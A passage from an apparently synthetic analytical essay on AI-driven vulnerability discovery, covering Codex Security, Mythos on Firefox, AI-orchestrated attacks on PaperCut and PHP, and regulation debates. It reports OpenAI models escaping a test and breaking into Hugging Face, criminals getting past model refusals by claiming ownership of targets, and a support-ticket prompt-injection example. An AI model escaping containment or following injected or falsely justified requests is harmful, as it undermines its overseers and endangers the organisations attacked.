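3. It tries to trigger the flaw in a sandbox, for example by creating two customers and downloading one's invoice from the other's account.
4. It attaches a patch that adds the missing check, for a person to review.

OpenAI estimated that about 1.2% of commits introduce bugs, so a project with 1,000 commits a month would get about twelve new bugs a month, which is a good reason to check every commit. The sandbox step also does what Heelan recommended by discarding suspected vulnerabilities that the agent can't confirm.

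OpenAI reported that Aardvark found 92% of the vulnerabilities in its "golden" test repositories, which contained both known flaws and flaws that testers had planted. Planting flaws avoids the problem of missing commits that Aitel complained about, since the tester knows when each flaw was added. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one programmers have overlooked for ten years. The figure also measures only recall, the share of flaws found, so an agent that flagged every line of code would score 100%.

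OpenAI gave more attention to false alarms in March 2026, when it renamed the agent and opened it to more customers. According to its *Codex Security now in research preview*, the rate of false positives had fallen by more than half during the beta, and findings with exaggerated severity had fallen by more than 90%. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the false positive rate could have dropped from 60% to 25%, or from 10% to 4%. Users could now edit the threat model and set up an environment like their own, where the agent could test flaws against the running system.

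In the 30 days before the launch, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, together slightly under one per hundred commits. OpenAI later released a version that people can run from their own computers, but it still sends the code to OpenAI's models, according to dsebastien's notes, *Codex Security*.

Aitel called his March challenge to Dailydave subscribers a "reverse ctf". Subscribers had to plant a flaw in code that Codex Security was monitoring and get it past the tool, whereas in an ordinary capture-the-flag contest hackers look for flaws that the organizers have planted. This would be a harder test than the golden repositories because the people planting the flaws would be trying to fool the tool. Nobody posted an entry in the archived thread.

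The agent's work on OpenSSH, the widely used open-source software with which administrators log in to remote computers, shows how hard it is to describe severity. Aitel and Geer mentioned that OpenAI had found a bug in OpenSSH and called it "ultimately non-exploitable". In a December 2025 podcast from the investment firm a16z, *The AI That Found A Bug In The World’s Most Audited Code*, OpenAI's Matt Knight described a memory corruption bug in OpenSSH. In its March announcement, OpenAI then named OpenSSH first among the projects to which it had reported "critical vulnerabilities", but its list of examples includes no CVE number for OpenSSH. OpenAI may have found a worse bug in the meantime. If it was the same bug, the announcement made a non-exploitable flaw sound like a risk.

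The findings in GnuTLS, a library for encrypted connections, are better documented, with three CVE numbers. One flaw writes a byte past the end of the reserved memory, one reads past the end, and one releases the same memory twice. The first flaw is in certtool, a separate command-line program for handling certificates, so a server that only uses the library to encrypt its connections doesn't run the faulty code.

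### Which of the 2025 limits still hold

Aitel and Geer wrote that LLMs could find flaws quickly but that judging whether anyone could exploit them was "firmly beyond current AI capabilities". They said a person had to work out whether an attacker's data could reach the flaw, which platforms and settings mattered, and whether built-in protections would stop the attack. That view is not entirely consistent with their claim later in the essay that LLMs can often foresee problems better than humans alone.

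By the spring of 2026, AI agents could do most of this work. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, an April 2026 blog post, describes a chain of four agents. The first reads the code file by file and lists hundreds of possible flaws. The second runs the program to find a path to each flaw, and the third changes the input until the program crashes. The last turns the crash into an exploit that gets past the program's protections. The post contrasts this with 2025, when people mostly asked a chatbot for a vulnerability report and often got plausible nonsense.

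In March 2026 the security company Calif reported that Claude had found a flaw in the core of the FreeBSD operating system and written a complete exploit that gave an attacker full control of the machine over the network. The main limit Aitel and Geer described had therefore held for about nine months. The part about settings is most of what still applies. Codex Security can test a flaw in a company's own environment, but someone at the company has to set up that environment and correct the threat model.

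They also thought that LLMs could not take in enough code at once to understand a large system. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, got around this by splitting up the work. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes running many jobs in parallel, in each of which an agent looks for bugs in one file and builds a test to prove them. This is similar to Salvati and McInerney's advice to give the model small, relevant pieces of code. The agents still found flaws that depend on distant parts of the browser, including a 15-year-old bug in how Firefox handles a label on web forms.

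One of these findings is close to what Aitel and Geer wanted from a knowing machine. Firefox shows web pages in a sandboxed process and keeps its more powerful functions in a parent process. The model found that a compromised page process could send a wallpaper image for the parent to decode. Nothing was wrong with the decoding itself, but if the image decoder ever had a flaw, an attacker could use this route to escape the sandbox. To find this, the model had to identify which data the parent should trust.

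Aitel and Geer had also listed obstacles to LLMs overtaking "even an average human" at finding bugs by reading code. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* called Mythos Preview "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers, and said Mozilla had found no category of vulnerability that humans could find and the model couldn't. But on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos found only one low-severity bug. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a 2026 forum post by a former penetration tester, treats the curl result as real but not decisive, since it may partly mean that curl had few flaws left.

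The same post returned to the argument about tests. The security company AISLE had shown that much smaller models could spot the flaws that made Mythos famous, but it gave them the vulnerable code snippets, with hints. Most recognized the FreeBSD flaw, and only one found a flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. The post's author objected that this doesn't show the models could have found the flaws by themselves. AISLE, which sells its own bug-finding system, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that searching a large codebase and recognizing a flaw are separate tasks that scale very differently. That is true, but it also means that a test of recognizing flaws is weak evidence of how well a model can search for them.

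It is less clear whether LLMs can discover a new kind of vulnerability, as the researchers who found Spectre did. Aaron Portnoy, an early organizer of the hacking contest Pwn2Own, argued in May 2026 that they couldn't, according to Three Buddy Problem's *Aaron Portnoy on Pwn2Own, the End of Easy Bugs, and AI-Fueled Offense* (2026). The Firefox results don't settle this, because Mozilla said that an elite human could have found all of the bugs. A passage on the programmer Simon Willison's blog suggests that most attacks don't require anything new, describing the search for vulnerabilities as matching known patterns and then working out whether an attacker can reach and exploit the flaw. If that is right, a model that seems to know where vulnerabilities are may be pointing to likely ones and testing its guesses well.

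### Counting the Firefox fixes

Mozilla announced in April 2026 that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. But the security advisory for the release (Mozilla 2026) had only 41 entries, and just three credited Claude. The newsletter Resilient Cyber passed on an analysis suggesting that the 271 fixes might amount to those three entries.

Mozilla's later explanation resolves the difference. Outside reports get an entry each, and there were 38 of these. Mozilla groups the bugs its own staff find, and the remaining three entries were groups of 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in total. The 271 bugs are in these groups, along with others that Mozilla found by fuzzing, by hand or with other models. The groups credit Mozilla's employees and its fuzzing team, so Claude's name doesn't appear there. The three entries that do name Claude cover bugs that Anthropic's researchers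 had sent in earlier, and aren't part of the 271 at all. (The advisory now has 43 entries, because Mozilla evidently added two more afterwards.)

The figure of 271 is therefore correct as a count of hazards. Mozilla rated 180 of the bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary behavior such as visiting a web page can trigger the bug. Mozilla usually bases this rating on the type of crash and doesn't build an exploit to check, so that it can spend the time fixing more bugs. An attacker would usually need to combine several of these flaws to take over a computer. Aitel and Geer's distinction between hazards and risks explains why a company can sensibly fix all 271 without knowing how many were risks.

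CVE numbers are a poor way to count what AI finds, because one number can cover 154 bugs, and flaws in a company's private code often get none. Aitel made a similar mistake in 2017, when he discarded Chrome duplicates that had no CVE number and so calculated a duplicate rate that was too low.

Public counts also lag behind discoveries. In May 2026 someone on Twitter asked where OpenAI's bugs were and whether Aitel was saving them for a conference talk. *May 6, 2026* (the grugq, 2026) reports that Aitel, apparently in reply, wrote that flaws take a long time to triage and fix and that "everyone is pretty slammed". Later that year the database PostgreSQL released its new version two months late. Willison attributed the delay mainly to the many flaws that people had found with AI.

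## Whether AI favors attackers, and whether to regulate it

In a June 2024 Dailydave post, *Felt Vampires in Policy World And You*, Aitel argued that AI would not turn weak attackers into dangerous ones, and that regulating AI because it can find zero-days would be futile (Aitel, 2024). He called LLMs "hamsters" and asked what size of hamster could move a country's hackers from the second tier to the first.

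He thought sorting adversaries into tiers only feels useful, because techniques spread too fast. His example was Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a Chinese group that got into US officials' email in 2023. The operation was impressive at the time, but a month later countless teams were using the same tricks, and people dismissed those teams as minor despite the damage they did. Anyone comparing fifteen years of hacks in a table is therefore judging old and new ones by different standards. Aitel added that a second-tier penetration testing team could have carried out most of the high-impact operations.

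He thought counting zero-days was no better, since what matters is having the right one at the right time. He mentioned a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites, that the researcher Orange Tsai had just published. PHP rejected certain requests that began with a hyphen, but Windows converted a different, obscure character into a hyphen after PHP had checked. A spreadsheet would count this flaw as one zero-day, the same as any other.

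Aitel argued against regulation on the grounds that fuzzers were then the best way to find zero-days, and that the dumbest ones usually worked best. A rule covering anything that finds zero-days would therefore cover simple tools that defenders use every day, much as the Wassenaar controls covered penetration testing software. He also pointed out that attackers often don't need zero-days, because they can ask people for passwords or look them up in leaked databases. In his view, a frightening adversary has "huge resources, huge motivation, and huge innovation", and AI doesn't supply these.

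A legislator could exempt fuzzers, so the first objection is mostly about drafting. The claim about weak attackers has a bigger problem, which comes from Aitel's own post. If a second-tier team can carry out most high-impact operations, then AI that gives thousands of people that team's skills could do enormous harm without producing any new first-tier adversaries.

### What weaker attackers have done with AI

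Researchers at the networking company Cisco collected records that criminals had left behind of their conversations with AI models. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines how much AI helps. One person with little understanding of programming got a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs. But the model had begun to object to the requests, so the person had to persuade it again for every repair. Skilled attackers built systems that kept finding zero-days to sell or report. This supports Aitel's view that AI most helps people who are already skilled.

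A Chinese-speaking hacker got much further in the fall of 2026 with very little effort. Snorre Fagerland, of the security company NorForge, had been searching the internet for copies of Cairn, a free system for running teams of AI agents, that users had accidentally left open to view. Fagerland found about two dozen in malicious use and watched the agents work. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), which carries a Reuters story on Fagerland's findings, reports that the hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. From September 25, the agents tried more than 1,200 sites, mostly without further help, and got into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. Fagerland estimated the total cost at $5,000, or about $50 per success.

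Fagerland is the source for how the agents worked, but the reporters themselves identified the victims from the activity on Cairn, and a few of the companies confirmed incidents. The reporters couldn't determine how much data the hacker had taken overall. The appliance maker SharkNinja said its site held only product support information, and the farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive data.

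This hacker was less capable than a national intelligence agency, and was careless enough to let a stranger watch. The short instructions named preferred tactics, so the hacker may have known quite a lot already. Still, $5,000 is not "huge resources", and 100 companies is a lot of victims for one person.

Jason Healey, whose group had estimated the NSA's stock of zero-days, argues in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026) that attackers like this matter. He points to the worms of the early 2000s, which copied themselves from one computer to the next. In January 2003, one of them, SQL Slammer, scanned over 90% of the internet in under ten minutes, and the bank where Healey worked disconnected from the internet for a week. The worms cost over $250 billion between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars. The people who wrote them didn't need great skill or resources,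 because nearly all computers had the same flaws. If Healey is right, the damage from AI will depend less on how skilled the attackers are than on how many machines remain unpatched.

### Whether there are too many bugs to fix

In their 2025 Lawfare essay, Aitel and Geer wrote that the biggest unknown was whether bugs are sparse or dense. If a program has six bugs, fixing one removes about a sixth of the problem. If it has 6,000, fixing one removes less than 0.02%, and the work is probably wasted.

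The number of flaws in a program also affects how often a defender's patch makes an attacker's exploit useless. Suppose an attacker and a defender each find one flaw at random. They have a one in six chance of finding the same one if the program has six flaws, and a one in 6,000 chance if it has 6,000. But AI tools don't search at random, so they may keep finding the same flaws even in a program that has thousands.

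Something like this happened with PHP in October 2026. Researchers using AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found two critical flaws, and the PHP Foundation announced that it would release patches on October 21. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dan Lorenc, whose company was helping to test the fixes. Lorenc says one of the original researchers told the company on the previous Friday that something was coming. That night, his team gave a leading model the prompt "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP", and it found the same issue. The team did not yet have the full details, but already knowing that PHP was worth searching made the task easier.

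Lorenc then shipped fixed versions early, and the embargo broke more than six hours before the planned release. Keeping the embargo until then might not have helped much, since Amazon reported that attackers had found the exploit as early as October 17. Several websites closed or stopped accepting posts while they waited for the patch. The Internet Archive came under attack, went offline briefly, and used Claude to write fixes for its older versions of PHP. Two days after the patch, Mowshowitz wrote that it was fortunate the attacks had not grown far larger.

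One of the flaws was 14 years old, and Mowshowitz notes that someone had found it in 2024 without thinking it important, so it may have been easy to find for some time. Fixing the flaws AI finds first therefore seems worthwhile even if many more remain, because attackers with similar tools are likely to find the same ones. That likelihood also weakens the argument for an agency keeping such a flaw secret for years.

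Aitel and Geer also predicted that AI would turn every patch into a public disclosure of the flaw it fixes. Someone who compares a program before and after a patch can see which code changed and work out what was wrong with it. This used to take an expert, so a software maker could fix a flaw quietly and expect few people to notice. With AI, many more people can do this quickly.

An attack on PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, followed this pattern. GreyNoise's *AI Orchestrated Campaign Against PaperCut NG/MF* gives the timeline:

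1. On August 27, 2026, PaperCut published a security advisory.
2. On August 31, an attacker who was probably Russian-speaking downloaded the advisory and the program's old and new versions. AI agents compared the two and developed exploits.
3. Just under four hours after starting, the attacker ran code on a real victim's server.
4. The next morning, hundreds of agents began a larger campaign. They broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and eventually into at least 440 servers.

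The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 organizations. That number is a poor measure of how well the other victims resisted, because the attacker hadn't followed up on all of them. Anyone who had installed the patch in the first four days was safe from these exploits, but Healey cites an average of 243 days for organizations to patch. Aitel and Geer were right that N-days would become more dangerous, and for most organizations they may now be a bigger problem than zero-days.

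### Rules for code that AI writes

Aitel and Geer also worried about losing track of the reasons for security decisions. People can usually ask a programmer why a change was necessary. If AI agents write the code, choose which threats matter and fix what they consider bugs, the people responsible may not understand why the agents considered something a bug. Tools such as Aardvark help somewhat by demonstrating a flaw before proposing a patch, but a demonstration doesn't explain why the agent ignored something else.

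In their essay, Aitel and Geer propose replacing periodic audits with continuous monitoring by AI, and they want stricter oversight of AI-generated code in high-impact systems. They also suggest keeping records of which models, prompts and datasets went into a program, similar to the lists of components that some software makers already provide. If a hospital learned that one version of a model often writes code that doesn't check who is allowed to open a patient's file, it could use these records to find all the code that version wrote and review it first. The records would save a lot of searching, but they wouldn't show whether the code was safe, and companies might not want to reveal their prompts.

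These proposals are consistent with *Felt Vampires*. In 2024 Aitel opposed regulating tools for their ability to find zero-days, while the essay proposes regulating the code that AI produces, especially where a failure would do the most harm. It is also easier to rank systems than attackers, because a regulator can know that a power station matters more than a recipe website without guessing how sophisticated an attacker is.

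But Aitel's old complaint about vague definitions applies here too. Programmers often accept an AI suggestion, rewrite half of it and ask the model to correct the rest. Aitel and Geer didn't say how much of the code AI would have to write for the stricter rules to apply, which systems count as high-impact, or who would enforce the rules. It might be simpler to set the same standard for all code in important systems.

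### Rebuilding software or changing incentives

By November 2025, Aitel doubted that defenders could ever patch enough. In *Defense ?*, Aitel (2025) considered converting every Linux program to Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory mistakes, but didn't know who would maintain the result. He asked whether people would instead have to "completely rebuild" how they make software, with an LLM as the intermediary for everything, but gave no details. Such a rebuild would bring a lot of business to companies like his employer.

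Chris Anley, another subscriber, replied the next day that this seemed dubious, and that someone going downhill should "reach for the brake, not the accelerator". Anley thought LLMs were useful for particular jobs, such as writing compulsory tests, looking for variants of known flaws and reducing the amount of code. But an LLM in the middle of everything could become a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a support ticket, and an agent with an administrator's password might follow them.

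Anley agreed that patching wasn't enough. A typical program depends on about 40 others, each of which depends on about 40 more, and in 2024 the public catalog gained a new vulnerability every 15 minutes. But Anley thought that the old defenses work and that companies don't use them because of perverse incentives. He didn't say which incentives he meant, but a familiar one is that a software maker saves money by shipping early while its customers pay for the break-ins. He had therefore come to favor regulation, and wanted hackers to help write it. He called regulation hard and dull but able to work at scale.

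Aitel didn't answer in the archived thread. The two suggestions are compatible, since a government could require safer software and companies could use LLMs to make it. Anley's is more convincing as a first step, because a better way of building software won't spread if companies have no reason to pay for it. Niels Provos, who used to run security at Google and Stripe, takes a similar view of incentives, according to Resilient Cyber's *You Don't Need a Frontier Model to Find Zero Days*. But he agrees with Aitel about patching, and in *The Day After the Zero-Days*, Provos (2026) recommends designs that make whole classes of bugs irrelevant.

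### How long attackers might have the advantage

Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at Georgia Tech, expects AI to help defenders more in the long run. In *AI in Cyber Conflict*, an essay for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, he argues that AI is good at spotting patterns quickly, which defense relies on, but bad at the creativity and deception that serious attacks require. AI makes attacks faster, but it also makes them noisier and less predictable.

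His main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face detected them almost immediately with help from its own AI agents. The PaperCut campaign also showed how unpredictable agents can be. The attacker told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including South Africa and China, but GreyNoise counted nine victims in South Africa and one in China.

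This fits Aitel's 2024 view that AI won't much change who the most dangerous adversaries are. However, Hugging Face is an AI company with agents monitoring its network. Of the 440 PaperCut victims, 204 were in education, and few schools can afford similar protection.

Maschmeyer himself expects a period in which attackers exploit organizations that are slow to adopt AI. Healey agrees but is more pessimistic about what follows. He thinks the benefits will go mainly to the "security one percent" and to customers of the biggest AI companies, leaving out many home routers, medical devices and industrial machines. Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, warns against confusing the next few years with the eventual outcome, and argues in *The End-State Fallacy* that AI is currently improving attacks faster than defenses. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Healey and Lahav about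 the present. Nobody can yet test Maschmeyer's long-run prediction, and a school hacked this year won't benefit even if he is right.

Aitel and Geer did not predict which side would win. They said that AI analysis of patches helps both.

### Who should have access to the models

If attackers have a temporary advantage, AI companies could shorten it by giving defenders new models first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities, to everyone, but trained it to refuse dangerous requests and relaxed the restrictions for security workers who proved their identity. Uren (2026) describes both approaches in *After Mythos, US Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* and reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more companies access to Mythos Preview.

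The argument for delaying the release of new models is that each one will let even people who know little about security find flaws that earlier models missed. Mozilla used early access to one model to fix 271 Firefox vulnerabilities before the public could use it. But Uren doubted that a 90-day delay would achieve much, because experts could already find similar flaws with older models. He recommended that the government first measure how many zero-days each release uncovers and whether software makers fix them.

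Uren's evidence came from Provos, whose *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* describes trying to reproduce an OpenBSD flaw that had helped make Mythos famous. The flaw was in code Provos himself had added in 1998. Sonnet 4.6, an older Claude model, found it by reading the code but couldn't demonstrate it. Opus 4.6 then demonstrated it, with some guidance, by writing a small fuzzer and crashing a real copy of the system. This was easier than what Mythos did, because Provos pointed the models at code he knew was faulty.

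His next result is stronger evidence. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, found a previously unknown, 18-year-old flaw in a different, widely used library. The flaw came from storing a number in too small a space. For example, a program that keeps only the last 16 bits of 65,546 is left with 10. It might then reserve ten bytes of memory and try to copy 65,546 bytes into that space. Provos did not name the library because its maintainers were still working on the fix. He later wrote that GLM 5.1 had also reproduced the OpenBSD result.

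An investigation cost about $30 with Sonnet or GLM and $150 with Opus. Provos ran GLM on Z.AI's computers, and a smaller model he tried could not do the job, so an ordinary workstation was not yet enough. He also put decades of experience into the harness, the software that controls what the models do next, but he published it, so other people can use it without that experience. The hacker Fagerland watched also relied on a free harness. Schneier argues more generally in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that a good harness can let a cheaper open model match a leading one.

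Aitel had built a similar harness two years earlier. CyberSecPolitics' *Automated LLM Bugfinders* (2024) describes a system of specialized agents. He had an ordinary Python program decide which agent works next because he thought LLMs were bad at carrying out large plans. Aitel didn't draw this conclusion in the post, but if much of a system's ability comes from software like this, a government that restricts only the model leaves an important part unregulated.

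Restrictions can also hinder defenders. When Provos needed an exploit to prove how serious the library flaw was, Claude refused, then completed two of seven smaller steps before refusing again. Hugging Face's staff couldn't get Claude to analyze the attack on their network, so they used Chinese open-weight models instead. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* objects that a list of approved organizations can't anticipate who will be attacked next. Meanwhile, Cisco Talos found that criminals often got past refusals just by claiming to own the target. But Talos studied people who had left records, so it probably missed many who gave up after a refusal.

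Delaying a new model still makes sense when its developer can use the time to get particular flaws fixed, as with Firefox. It makes less sense as a lasting policy, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Aitel has apparently said little in public about any of this. In July 2024 he dismissed fears of uncensored open-weight models, and in *Automated LLM Bugfinders* he remarked that there were already proposals to control exports of "the exact things everyone I know is working on". He included an extract from the ENFORCE Act, a bill that would let the Commerce Department restrict exports of some AI systems, but didn't analyze it. He does not seem to have published an opinion on licensing powerful models or restricting open-weight ones. *Felt Vampires* argues against one reason for such rules, that a model can find zero-days. A government could have other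 reasons, such as a model's ability to carry out an entire attack by itself.
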